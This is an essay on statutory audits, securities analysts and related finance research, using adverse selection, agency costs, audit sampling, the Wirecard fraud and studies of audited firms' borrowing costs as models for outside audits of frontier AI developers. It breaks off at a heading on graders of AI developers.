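# Statutory audit, analyst coverage and credit rating as models for outside audits of frontier AI developers

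## What outsiders cannot see, and the case for copying finance

Investors and lenders know less about a company than its managers do. Three institutions narrow this gap. Most countries require large companies to hire an independent firm to examine their accounts, which is called a statutory audit. Analysts at banks and research firms follow companies and publish profit forecasts. Rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to fail to repay. Many proposals, and since 2026 several laws, call for outside examiners to do similar work on frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI systems at or near the best current performance.

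Both settings involve *information asymmetry*, in which one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other cannot easily check. A seller may know before a deal that the goods are poor, and economists call the problem created by such hidden quality *adverse selection*. They call the problem created by hidden conduct *moral hazard*, as when someone stops taking care after receiving the money.

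### Hidden quality before a deal

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained adverse selection with used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). Someone who has driven a car for a year has a good idea of whether it is sound, but a buyer looking it over doesn't, so sound cars and lemons sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a sound car, who keeps it. The cars still on offer are then worse on average, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

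Akerlof showed that this can go on until nothing sells. In his model the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values the same car at 1.5x, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth only 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody buys. Akerlof thought the main harm of dishonesty was the honest trade it prevents, on top of the money that cheated buyers lose.

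The lemons problem can also affect shares. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Lemon Shocks Hurt Aggregate Investment* describes research by finance professor Thomas Winberry and colleagues in which firms know the true value of their assets but investors do not. Weak firms then want to raise money in the same market as strong ones, where they get a better price.

Suppose the goods are AI systems (the numbers here are invented). A careful system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to make, while a careless one is worth 40 and costs 20. Buyers know that half of all sellers are of each kind, but they cannot tell which seller is which, so they will pay at most the average value of 70. Careful sellers leave because that is 10 less than their cost. Once buyers realize that only careless systems remain, the price falls to 40. Each careful system that is not made would have been worth 20 more to a buyer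 than it cost to make.

Markets have ways of coping when buyers know less than sellers about quality. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, restaurant and hotel chains, and the licensing of doctors and barbers. Econlib, an online economics library, adds Carfax, a cheap way to look up a used car's repair history. Akerlof also allowed that government could sometimes improve matters, and he warned that the private institutions that arise to solve the problem may gain too much power. Some of these remedies carry over to AI better than others. A guarantee, for instance, is worth little if the possible damage exceeds everything the seller owns.

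An MIT lecture describes a "full disclosure principle" as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best seller does so. Buyers then think less of those who have kept quiet, so the next-best seller comes forward, and this continues until only the worst have reason to stay silent. This depends on proof, and a careless AI developer can claim to test its systems thoroughly as easily as a careful one can. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, see a risk of adverse selection for this reason: responsible developers pay more for safety, while less cautious ones can make similar claims more cheaply.

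### What an audit does to the price

An auditor now enters the invented market and charges 10 for an examination. Every careful system passes. So does a share q of the careless ones, because the auditor makes mistakes, or sees too little, or doesn't look very hard. Out of 100 sellers who all apply, 50 careful ones pass and 50q careless ones pass. The average worth of a passed system, and so the price buyers will pay for it, is

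(50 × 100 + 50q × 40) / (50 + 50q) = (100 + 40q) / (1 + q).

A careful seller has to recover 80 for the system and 10 for the audit, so the price must be at least 90. That holds only while q is at most 0.2.

| Share of careless systems that pass (q) | Price of a passed system | Careful seller's profit after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 94.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 86.2 | −3.8 |
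| 0.5 | 80 | −10 |
| 1 | 70 | −20 |

Careful sellers leave this market even if an auditor catches half of the careless ones. At the break-even point, one in six systems that pass the audit still comes from a careless seller.

The table assumes that both kinds of seller apply, but careless ones may not. If a system without a pass still sells for 40, a pass adds at most 60. With q at 0.1, that chance is worth 6 on average, which is less than the fee of 10, so careless sellers don't apply and passed systems sell for the full 100. Once q rises above one in six, careless sellers gain by applying. The fee therefore helps keep careless sellers out, and a cheaper audit weakens that effect. At a fee of 5, careful sellers could tolerate a q of up to one third, but careless sellers would start applying at one in twelve.

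Buyers also have to believe the figure. If they think q is 0.5, they pay 80 for a passed system however good the auditor is, and the careful seller loses 10 on each one. If they think q is zero but the auditor passes everybody, they pay 100 for systems worth 70 on average. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) makes the general point that auditing can add to trust only if people trust the auditors.

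### Hidden conduct after a deal

A buyer who has chosen well can still lose out later, because the other side may behave differently once it has the money. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analyzed this problem for managers and shareholders. They described an agency relationship, in which one person (the principal) engages another (the agent) to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal.

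Their main case is a manager who owns a firm outright and then sells part of it. While he owns everything, a dollar spent on a grander office costs him a dollar. If he sells 40 per cent to outsiders, the same dollar costs him 60 cents and them 40, so he spends more on the office. Shareholders can pay to watch and restrain him, which Jensen and Meckling called monitoring. He can also pay to restrict himself, which they called bonding, and one of their examples is a contract guaranteeing that a public accountant will audit the accounts. Some loss remains after both, since nobody can make an agent behave perfectly at no cost. Monitoring, bonding and this residual loss are together the *agency costs*.

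In their model, the owner-manager bears the full cost of his perks and of monitoring them, even if investors pay for the monitoring, because they foresee both costs and pay that much less for the shares. He therefore has a reason to ask for an audit himself, as long as it raises the value of the firm by more than it costs him in money and lost perks. Jensen and Meckling offered this as an explanation of why managers would hire independent auditors voluntarily. They thought analysts' work could raise the value of companies in the same way, even if the analysts' own picks never beat the market.

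The result assumes that investors judge correctly, on average, what monitoring will achieve. Jensen and Meckling also postponed analyzing very large corporations whose managers own little or none of the company. Other writers have put less faith in private contracts. According to Ma (2025), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, whose book on the modern corporation came out in 1932, saw self-dealing by managers as the central danger and looked mainly to the law to stop it.

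What AI developers do after an audit is hard to ignore, because they keep changing systems they have already sold. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, companies frequently updated their systems without giving outside assessors the access to reassess the risks. In the invented market, a seller who passed the audit and then built the next version carelessly would save 60 on every system and keep the certificate.

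### What a frontier developer makes, and who is outside

A frontier developer's main product is a model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers called *weights*. The company sets these numbers by training the model on huge amounts of text, code, images and other material, called the training data. It then adds safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests, adding filters that look for misuse, and restricting who can access the computers that store the weights. A safety claim can be about any of these, or about how the company decides that a system is ready for release.

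Brundage and colleagues name users, insurers, investors and policymakers as outsiders. The list should also include people who have never used the product but could be harmed by a cyberattack carried out with its help.

What these people can find out for themselves depends on the kind of quality in question. Some qualities come out in use, like the soundness of Akerlof's car. A firm that has an AI system write software soon learns whether the software runs. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, take two further terms from research on certification. *Credence attributes* are qualities that an outsider can identify only after many observations or at great cost, so that in practice it takes an expert or an organised body to judge them. *Potemkin attributes* are qualities that nobody can identify from outside at all, because the facts are available only to insiders.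 (The name recalls the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.)

Ordinary use settles few claims about AI safety. Whether a model treats different groups of people alike, or withstands a rare kind of attack, is a credence matter. One customer's conversations reveal almost nothing about it, but a team that runs thousands of trials can measure it. Whether the company carried out the tests it describes and which employees can copy the weights are Potemkin matters, which no amount of chatbot use can settle. Cihon and colleagues list security under both headings, which seems right, since repeated attacks on the product can expose some weaknesses while others lie entirely within the company.

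Outsiders cannot learn everything they need from what AI developers publish. According to Brundage and colleagues, published material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and readers usually cannot tell whether the result would hold elsewhere or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. A developer may also keep a dangerous system for internal use, leaving no public product for anyone to test.

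In Akerlof's used-car market, the seller knows the car's quality. AI developers may misrepresent what they know, as *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out, but they may also not know how their models will behave, because a model has so many possible behaviours and its inner workings are so hard to understand. Akerlof noted that if owners and buyers have the same estimates of quality, trade goes on much as it would with full information. Shared ignorance can still hurt people, however, including some who had no part in the sale. An outside examiner of AI developers would therefore have to check what the company says and also look for what it has missed. Brundage and colleagues include both tasks in their definition of a frontier AI audit.

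*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) accepts that developers may withhold information to protect commercial secrets or personal information, or to prevent misuse. Model weights are the clearest case, since anyone who obtains them can copy and share them. Details of how a model might help with a biological weapon are another, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers already withhold some of these. Much of the remaining information would mean little to a reader without expert training. But developers can also cite legitimate reasons for secrecy when those reasons don't apply.

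An auditor can see a company's restricted material under agreed conditions and tell everyone else whether the company's claims are true, without passing the material on. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) favours independent assessment as an intermediate solution because full secrecy prevents outside oversight and full disclosure may give away proprietary technology.

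### The argument for transfer

The case for copying finance comes down to five premises.

1. Audits, analyst coverage and credit ratings do narrow the gap between managers and investors.
2. AI developers make claims that are definite enough for somebody to check.
3. Outside auditors can get the evidence they need to check them.
4. Rules and incentives can keep those auditors honest.
5. Somebody with influence over the developer acts on what the auditors report.

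If all five premises are true, outside audits should do for AI developers roughly what they do for companies that raise money from the public. The argument is only as strong as its weakest premise. In the invented market, q rises if there is no agreed test of carefulness, or if the auditor cannot see the evidence or has a reason to overlook it. Even if q is zero, a careful seller gains nothing from the certificate when customers ignore it.

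Brundage and colleagues regard financial auditing as perhaps the richest source of analogies for AI audits, because it shows that professionals can examine highly sensitive information and report on it in a standard form. They also draw warnings from Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after their auditors failed to stop large accounting frauds.

Developers have begun to publish claims that an auditor could check. Many publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them, and a system card, which reports on the tests and safeguards of a particular model. An auditor also needs criteria, the rules for judging these claims. In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* noted that nobody had yet established techniques and best practices for auditing AI systems. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described the standards as nascent but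 evolving rapidly.

Supporters of the idea are more confident that auditors can get access to evidence. Companies in other industries routinely show their secrets to financial auditors, potential acquirers and the testers they hire to break into their computers. Brundage and colleagues think similar arrangements are achievable for AI. How much an auditor must see depends on how much confidence readers want, and Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to describe that confidence.

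Auditors' honesty raises the same problem of hidden conduct as developers' behavior, because the public cannot watch either at work. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* calls for strong incentives for auditors to report accurately and protection for those who raise concerns. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argues that government, civil society and others should hold auditors to account.

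A bad report must also have consequences for the developer. Cihon and colleagues argue that a certification scheme can change behaviour only if failure damages a developer's reputation or loses it customers, and if customers know enough to penalise failure. Buyers, investors and insurers can impose some of these consequences by paying less or refusing to deal with the developer. But a person who might be harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack has no purchase to withhold, so a regulator, a court or an insurer would have to read the report and act on it to protect that person.

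## How a statutory audit works and what it achieves

Each year a company's managers prepare its accounts. The auditor checks them against agreed rules and gives an opinion on whether they are fair, but not on whether the company is well run or its shares are worth buying.

### The accounts and the rules behind them

The main accounts are a balance sheet, which lists what the company owns and owes on a particular day, and an income statement, which shows its revenue, costs and profit for the year. The managers remain responsible for both, even when the auditor finds mistakes and persuades them to make corrections.

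A word like "revenue" can mean several things, but accounting rules define it, so an auditor can point to a written rule instead of arguing about what it ought to mean. Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription in January for £300 and the customer pays at once. At the end of the year the company still owes the customer two years of service, so it must report £100 as revenue and the other £200 as a liability. A manager who reports the whole £300 as revenue that year breaks the rules under both International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which most countries use or accept, and US Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (US GAAP), which American companies use.

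Accountants call adjustments like the £200 *accruals*. Accruals make a year's profit a better guide to how the business is doing, but many of them are estimates of things like how many customers will never pay or how long a machine will last. Managers can therefore make mistakes or cheat more easily with accruals than with cash.

Before testing anything, the auditor decides how big an error has to be to matter. An error is *material* if it would change a reasonable reader's decision. A common rule of thumb for a profitable company is 5 per cent of profit before tax, so the threshold for a company with a pre-tax profit of £20 million is £1 million. Small errors can add up, so auditors keep a running list of them and use a lower threshold when they test individual accounts. A small error can also be material because of its effect, such as a £50,000 error that turns a loss into a profit or hides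 that the company has broken the terms of a loan.

### Why outsiders can check accounts

Companies record every transaction in at least two places, a method called double entry. If a company sells goods for £500 on credit, its bookkeeper records £500 of revenue and a £500 debt that the customer owes. When the customer pays, the debt disappears and the bank balance rises by the same amount.

The two sides of the books must agree, but this proves little on its own, because a dishonest bookkeeper can invent both halves of an entry. However, an invented £500 sale leaves the books showing £500 owed to the company that nobody is going to pay. The company can leave the debt there, write it off and lose the false profit, or invent a payment, in which case the books show cash that isn't in the bank. An auditor can look for any of these.

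This search is possible because other parties, such as the customer and the bank, keep their own records and have reasons to keep them accurate. Arruñada (2026) argues in *Observable but not verifiable* that accounting developed around transactions because third parties could verify them, so investors and lenders could hold managers to the numbers. Valuations are harder to check because they depend on what people expect to happen.

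An auditor of an AI developer has fewer outside records to check the company's claims against. When a company runs a safety test on its own model, usually no customer or bank has a matching record of the result.

### How much testing is enough

A large company may have millions of transactions, and no auditor checks them all. The auditor first learns how the business works and where a material error is most likely. The auditor then examines the company's *internal controls*, the procedures it uses to prevent and catch mistakes. For instance, a company may require one employee to approve each payment and a different one to send it. The auditor can check a sample of payments to see whether two people were involved. If the controls work, the auditor needs to do less direct testing of the figures.

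Auditors describe this trade-off with a formula called the audit risk model:

AR = IR × CR × DR

- Audit risk (AR) is the chance that the accounts contain a material error and the auditor approves them anyway.
- Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that such an error would arise if the company had no controls.
- Control risk (CR) is the chance that the controls fail to stop it.
- Detection risk (DR) is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it.

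Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of at most 5 per cent. The business is complicated, so inherent risk is 80 per cent, and its controls are mediocre, so control risk is 50 per cent. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5 per cent. At that level, out of 100 companies like this one, 40 would have a material error when the auditor started testing, and the auditor would miss the error in five of them.

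A second formula gives the number of items an auditor must check to reach a given detection risk. If a share p of the items in an account is wrong, a randomly chosen item is right with probability 1 − p, and n randomly chosen items are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who finds no errors and wants to be 95 per cent sure that the error rate is below p needs this probability to be at most 5 per cent. For small p that takes about 3/p items, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The auditor needs about 60 items (exactly 59) to rule out an error rate of 5 per cent, and about 300 to rule out 1 per cent. These numbers are nearly the same whether the account has ten thousand items or ten million.

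The rule applies only if the sample has no errors. One error in 60 items is consistent with a true error rate of nearly 8 per cent, so the auditor has to test more items or find out what went wrong.

An auditor can combine the two formulas by using the permitted detection risk in place of 5 per cent. In the table, inherent risk stays at 80 per cent and audit risk at 5 per cent, and an account counts as materially wrong when 5 per cent of its items are wrong.

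| Control risk | Permitted detection risk | Items to test, if all are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no useful controls) | 6.25% | 55 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 41 |
| 20% | 31.25% | 23 |

In this example, good controls reduce the number of items the auditor has to test from 55 to 23. But the formula relies on the auditor's judgments of inherent risk and control risk, which are not measurements. An auditor who overrates the controls will test 23 items when they should test 55.

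### How fraud gets through

Random sampling works well for finding honest mistakes, which tend to be scattered through the accounts. But a fraudster can put the whole fraud into one invented contract. If that contract is one item among 10,000, a random sample of 60 has a 0.6 per cent chance of including it. Even if the sample includes the contract, the fraudster may have forged paperwork that looks perfect.

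Auditors look at all the largest items and at unusual entries, especially those that managers made just before the end of the year. They also ask banks and customers in writing to confirm what the company has recorded. The replies should go straight to the auditor, since a reply that passes through the company may be forged.

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably didn't exist. Its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), had approved its accounts for years. Cash is normally among the easiest things to check, because a bank can confirm the balance. But the Financial Times reported that for at least three years EY didn't ask a Singapore bank to confirm money Wirecard claimed to have there. EY had instead accepted documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

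Auditors were missing frauds of this kind a century ago. *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) mentions a case from the 1920s in which Touche Niven, a forerunner of Deloitte, failed to uncover overstated customer debts. In both cases the books listed an asset that didn't exist, as one would expect if somebody had invented sales. An auditor who asked the right outsider could have discovered that the asset was missing.

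Near the end of the audit, the managers sign a letter called a *management representation*, in which they accept responsibility for the accounts and confirm that they have given the auditor all relevant records and disclosed any fraud they know about. A manager who has forged a contract will presumably sign it too, so the auditor may not use the letter in place of other evidence. Its main value is to make later claims of ignorance or misunderstanding harder to believe. If managers refuse to sign, the auditor will normally decline to give an opinion.

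### What the auditor promises

An auditor who finds the accounts fair in all material respects under the chosen rules gives an *unqualified* opinion, often called a clean one. If there is a material problem in one area but the rest is reliable, the opinion is *qualified*. An *adverse* opinion means that the accounts as a whole are misleading. If the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to judge, they issue a *disclaimer*, declining to give an opinion.

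Even a clean opinion offers only *reasonable assurance*, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, because the auditor has tested samples and relied on judgment. Many people assume that an auditor will find any serious fraud and will warn them if the company is about to fail. Accountants call the difference between these expectations and what auditors promise the *expectations gap*.

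Silicon Valley Bank received a clean audit opinion shortly before it failed in 2023. Arruñada disagrees with the many people who took this as an audit failure. The bank's depositors were likely to withdraw their money at the same time, and its securities had lost value that it did not yet have to report as a loss, but neither fact made the accounts wrong under the rules. Government examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed its interest-rate risk and ready cash, but did not get them fixed in time. Arruñada adds that if the auditor had publicly warned of a run on the bank, the warning might have started one.

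This defence is fair to the auditor, but it is little comfort to a depositor who thought "clean" meant "safe". Auditors have also contributed to the gap. Using software to analyse old annual reports, Bourveau and colleagues found that American audit statements grew about 50 per cent longer around 1934. Auditors had previously testified to a company's financial position, but now gave an opinion on whether it had followed accepted accounting principles. *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, a lawsuit over a fraud that an auditor had missed, strengthened the push for lower expectations.

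### Evidence that fits in a file

Auditors sometimes know more than they can prove. Suppose a bank's auditor notices that a borrower has used up its credit line, is paying its suppliers late and has just lost an important customer. The loan is probably going bad. But the borrower hasn't missed a payment yet, so the auditor couldn't prove to a court that the bank has lost money. Arruñada, who gives this example, calls such information *observable* but not *verifiable*.

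An auditor who suspects that a borrower will default has reason to wait for a missed payment before acting, because in a dispute a court or an inspector will ask what evidence in the file supported the decision. Arruñada calls this *defensive auditing* and argues that it leaves readers with less information than the auditor has. The problem grows as accounting rules require more forecasts. Banks, for example, must now estimate losses on their loans before any borrower defaults. If every bank's auditor waits for the same kind of proof, losses that built up gradually at different banks will all appear in the accounts at once.

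Arruñada makes this case mainly by reasoning about incentives and doesn't measure how much auditors leave out. He also discusses evidence that inspecting auditors has benefits. Aobdia, Dou and Kim (2021) found that banks made fewer loans for resale after the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, criticised their auditors' work on such deals. Arruñada replies that one would expect inspections to work there because these deals leave a paper trail. He accepts that somebody has to be able to check the auditors, and that without proof a court can't distinguish an honest misjudgment from negligence. A rule that gave auditors more freedom to use their judgment would therefore also protect careless ones.

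In his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, the British accounting scholar Michael Power described how organisations under audit tend to produce what auditors can easily check, such as written procedures and complete records, whether or not the work improves. An AI developer could respond to audits in the same way, by thoroughly documenting its easiest safety tests.

### Do audited firms borrow more cheaply?

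If audits narrow the information gap between managers and outsiders, lenders should charge audited firms less. This is hard to test on listed companies because nearly all of them must be audited, so there is no unaudited group to compare them with. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2011) examines private American companies, which can generally choose whether to be audited.

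Minnis used a confidential database of accounts that banks and accounting firms had entered for their clients. An earlier version of the study, Minnis (2010), describes 26,005 yearly records from 2001 to 2008. About a quarter of the accounts had been audited. The others had only a compilation, in which the accountant gives no assurance, or a review, in which the accountant reports only that they noticed nothing wrong. The average company had $6.5 million in assets.

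In the main model of the published study, audited firms paid interest rates about 0.69 percentage points lower than unaudited firms. The estimate in the earlier version was 0.64 points, which would save a firm with the average debt of $3.6 million about $23,000 a year, or roughly 6 per cent of the average firm's profit before tax.

Firms that choose to have audits may be better firms that would have paid lower interest rates anyway. Minnis tried to deal with this by using differences between American states in accountant licensing rules and business taxes, which affect how common audits are. He assumed that the share of audited firms in a state changes a firm's chance of having an audit but has no direct effect on its interest rate. That let him estimate what the same firms would have paid with and without an audit. He also took account of state limits on bank branches, since competition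 between banks could affect interest rates too.

Lenders gave more weight to audited figures when setting interest rates. If two firms covered their interest payments better than average by the same margin, the audited firm got a rate reduction 0.16 points larger. Accruals in audited accounts also predicted the next year's cash flow better, mainly among smaller firms, which are likely to have weaker bookkeeping. This supports the idea that auditors improve the numbers, although well-run firms might both keep better books and be more likely to hire an auditor.

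Cassar (2011), in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, was not fully convinced by Minnis's findings. Every firm in the database already used an outside accountant, while many private firms don't. Minnis also lacked data on the terms of the loans and on the people who ran the firms, both of which affect interest rates. Lenders have other ways to check on a small business, including tax returns, credit scores and years of dealing with its owner. Cassar also reported doubts about the state comparison and cited Allee and Yohn's study of 1,481 representative American firms, which found no link between audits and interest rates. But Minnis's results could also understate the effect of audits, which may matter more for the smaller and riskier firms that the database left out.

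Until 2010 every Swedish limited company had to have an audit. A reform then let a company opt out if it met at least two of three conditions: no more than three employees, no more than 1.5 million kronor in assets, and no more than 3 million kronor in sales. In *Do audited firms have a lower cost of debt?*, Huq, Hartwig and Rudholm (2022) used these thresholds to separate the effect of an audit from differences between firms that choose one and firms that don't. They found that audited firms paid 0.47 percentage points less on their debt, and that hiring a big, well-known auditor saved them almost nothing more. Audits mattered least in agriculture, where a single bank had 74 per cent of the market and a century of experience, and so had less to learn from an auditor.

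Other researchers have found the opposite. *The value of a voluntary audit in debt financing* (Tervo and Jokipii, 2018) found, in 5,254 observations of small private companies, that those with a voluntary audit paid slightly more interest. *Cost of debt for private firms revisited* (Ichev, Koren and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference in data from 2006 to 2022 on 7,420 small firms, none of which had to have an audit. The firms that chose one paid about 1.7 percentage points more, whether or not they used one of the four biggest accounting firms.

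These audits probably did not make the firms look worse than they were. Ichev and colleagues explain that some firms choose an audit because they are struggling to get a loan. The audit gets them the loan, but at a high interest rate that reflects their risk. Without the audit, such a firm might have got no loan at all, and a comparison of interest rates misses that benefit.

The Swedish estimate is probably the best guide to how an audit affects the interest rate, since it uses a legal change that firms didn't choose. But it still depends on how well the researchers allowed for differences between firms of different sizes. A reduction of half a percentage point is worth having, but small enough that a lender with good information of its own might not offer it. The evidence on accuracy is more direct. A 2013 study by Clatworthy and Peel, cited by Huq and colleagues, found that unaudited accounts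 of private firms were twice as likely to contain errors as audited ones.

### Choosing an audit and having to have one

A firm that chooses an audit reveals something about itself before the auditor has found anything. Clive Lennox and Jeff Pittman tested this idea in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (2011), using 5,139 small private British companies that had to have an audit in 2003 but could drop it in 2004. Of these, 3,440 kept the audit and 1,699 dropped it at once, according to Lennox's article for accountants in Singapore, ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*.

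The companies that kept their audit had one in both years, so readers of their accounts had the same assurance as before. Yet Lennox and Pittman found that these companies' credit ratings rose, even after allowing for changes in the economy and in the companies' size and performance. The only new information was that the companies had chosen to be audited when they didn't have to be. Ratings fell for the companies that dropped their audit, but the effect of the bad signal this sent can't be separated from the effect of losing the assurance.

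A compulsory audit hides this signal. To use invented numbers, suppose 2 per cent of the companies that would keep an audit will fail to repay a loan, compared with 5 per cent of those that would drop it. While every company must have an audit, a lender who can't tell the two kinds apart sees an average risk of about 3 per cent and charges everyone for that. Once companies can choose, those that keep the audit borrow more cheaply and the rest pay more. The lender has learned something useful, but the higher costs for one group offset the savings for the other.

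What lenders learn from a voluntary audit depends on why firms choose one. In Britain, companies that chose an audit seem to have been more trustworthy than those that didn't. Among the firms that Ichev and colleagues studied, those that chose an audit often couldn't borrow without one. A voluntary audit of an AI developer would be ambiguous in the same way if some developers wanted one because they were careful and others because a worried customer had insisted.

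A legal requirement mainly adds coverage. A third of the British companies dropped the audit as soon as they could, and under a voluntary system outsiders learn little about the accounts of companies like these. Lennox gives the standard argument for compulsion, that an audit also benefits people who don't pay for it, such as banks and potential shareholders. Companies ignore this benefit when they decide whether to buy an audit, so they may buy too few. He notes that the argument is weak when few outsiders benefit, as with a small family business.

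Requiring more companies to have audits doesn't guarantee that the extra audits are thorough. In 2003, when audits were still compulsory for them, British companies that soon dropped their audits paid an average of £4,270, while those that kept them paid £5,680. A significant difference remained after Lennox and Pittman allowed for company size and the choice of audit firm. Lennox thinks the companies that dropped their audits had been buying as little auditing as they could.

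A legal requirement may also extend auditing to fewer companies than expected. Bourveau and colleagues studied 1,528 American public companies around 1934, when Congress made audits compulsory for listed companies. About 80 per cent were already audited in 1933, up from less than 30 per cent in 1900, and the new law raised the share by at most 8 percentage points. Compared with companies that already had audits, those forced to have them saw no significant change in their market value or in how easily investors could trade their shares.

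This is good evidence that many companies will pay for audits when investors want them. It is weaker evidence against making audits compulsory, because the law forced some large companies to have them, and a comparison between companies would not show any increase in trust across the whole market. Investors in the 1930s could refuse to buy shares in a company without an auditor. Bystanders at risk from AI cannot do this, so a rule that covers every developer would do more for them than for investors.

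Lennox has continued to look for ways to show what audits are worth. One idea in his recent work is to make companies publish their unaudited accounts next to the audited ones, so that investors could see what the auditor had changed (USC Marshall, *Marshall Faculty Publications, Awards, and Honors*, 2026). He doesn't claim this would be good policy, and wants regulators to test such rules in randomised trials first.

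## Analyst coverage and the public graders of AI developers

An audit does not cover how a company compares with its rivals or how much it will earn next year. Investors get much of that information from securities analysts, most of whom work for banks and brokerage firms. Several organisations now grade AI developers in a similar way and, like analysts, have no right to inspect the companies they cover.

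### What analysts do

Most analysts follow a few companies in one industry. They read the accounts, talk to customers and suppliers, and compare rival companies' announcements. Large listed companies usually hold a quarterly conference call on their results, where analysts can question the managers while shareholders listen.

Analysts mainly produce forecasts of earnings per share. If they expect $1.00 on average and the company reports 90 cents, the 10-cent shortfall is an *earnings surprise*. Data companies store the forecasts, so anyone can find out which analysts are usually close. In the United States, the company's auditor reviews its quarterly figures and fully audits its annual ones, so someone other than the managers has checked the earnings against which forecasts are judged.

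Until 2000, American companies could give favoured analysts important news before anyone else. An analyst who criticised the managers risked losing these tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended the practice with Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"). A listed company that deliberately tells an analyst something important to investors must now tell the public at the same time. If it does so by accident, it must publish the information promptly, generally within 24 hours. Analysts may still reach an important conclusion by combining many facts that are unimportant on their own.

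### What happens when an analyst leaves

What analysts add is hard to measure because they choose which companies to follow. Decourt, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Information Asymmetry Index*, asked certified analysts which of two Brazilian companies gave investors better information. The number of analysts following a company was one of four features linked to their answers, but analysts may prefer to follow companies that are already open. The effect of losing an analyst is also hard to measure. An analyst who expects bad news may quietly drop a company to avoid offending its managers, and the share price may then fall because of the bad news rather than the lost coverage.

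Kelly and Ljungqvist (2009), in *Testing Asymmetric-Information Asset Pricing Models*, avoided this problem by studying 43 American brokerage firms that closed their research departments between 2000 and early 2008. The closures ended 4,429 cases of an analyst covering a company, for reasons unrelated to the company. Kelly and Ljungqvist checked this by looking at the companies' next earnings. These tended to disappoint when a broker had dropped a company for other reasons, but not after a closure.

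On the day investors learned of a closure, the affected companies' shares fell by 0.45 to 1.12 per cent, depending on the benchmark, and they had not recovered a month later. The shares fell even though the average company had more than ten analysts and had lost only one. The companies' later earnings surprises were also 13.8 per cent larger than those of similar companies.

Kelly and Ljungqvist explain the fall with a model in which some investors replace the lost research with their own and others can't afford to. Investors without research cannot tell whether a price is falling because of bad news or because a shareholder needs cash, so they hold the shares only at a lower price. The trading data fit the model, since large institutions bought the affected shares while small investors sold. In the published version, Kelly and Ljungqvist (2012) used three natural experiments and again found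 that prices fall when information becomes more unequal.

Nearly all of the study period came after Regulation FD, which suggests that analysts can tell investors something new without private tips. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to grade AI developers from outside. But the model also implies that investors would lose almost nothing if an analyst whose forecasts are mostly noise stopped covering a company, so a grade based on public documents has to be reasonably accurate to be worth having.

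Competition between analysts also helps reduce bias in their forecasts. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk tested this in *Competition and Bias* (2010), using 15 mergers between brokerage firms. When two brokers that cover the same company merge, they usually drop one of the two analysts for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. Forecasts for these companies became more optimistic relative to forecasts for similar companies. The change was largest for companies that few analysts had covered before the merger.

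Analysts also seem to affect how managers behave. In *Analyst Coverage and Earnings Management* (2008), Frank Yu found that companies with more analysts manipulated their reported profits less, judging by their accruals. Honest companies might attract more analysts, so he also looked at changes in coverage caused by brokers growing or shrinking, or by a company joining the S&P 500. But much of his data comes from before Regulation FD, when analysts could still get private information.

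Close attention to one number can also have bad effects. Rustom Irani and David Oesch (2016) found that managers who lost an analyst in a broker merger used more accounting tricks to raise profits, but did less harm to the business to meet profit targets, for example by cutting useful spending. Analyst coverage had apparently led managers to replace some accounting tricks with harmful business decisions. Grades, like audits, could lead an AI developer to favour the safety work that outsiders check.

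### Who pays for the research

Investors can easily share research, so few are willing to pay for it. Kelly and Ljungqvist explain that brokers traditionally gave it away and covered the cost with income from trading and investment banking. The banking income created a conflict of interest. A bank earns large fees for helping a company sell new shares, and a company is unlikely to hire a bank whose analyst advises against buying them.

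After the technology boom of the late 1990s, investigators found emails in which analysts ridiculed shares they were recommending to the public. In 2003 ten large firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in a settlement with the SEC, New York's attorney general and other regulators. The firms had to separate their analysts from their bankers and stop basing analysts' pay on banking business. They also had to give customers research from independent firms for five years.

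The settlement reduced a bias in brokers' research, but it also made it harder to pay for that research with banking fees at a time when trading income was falling. Many brokers responded by shrinking or closing their research departments, and some of those closures are in Kelly and Ljungqvist's data.

### Four graders of AI developers

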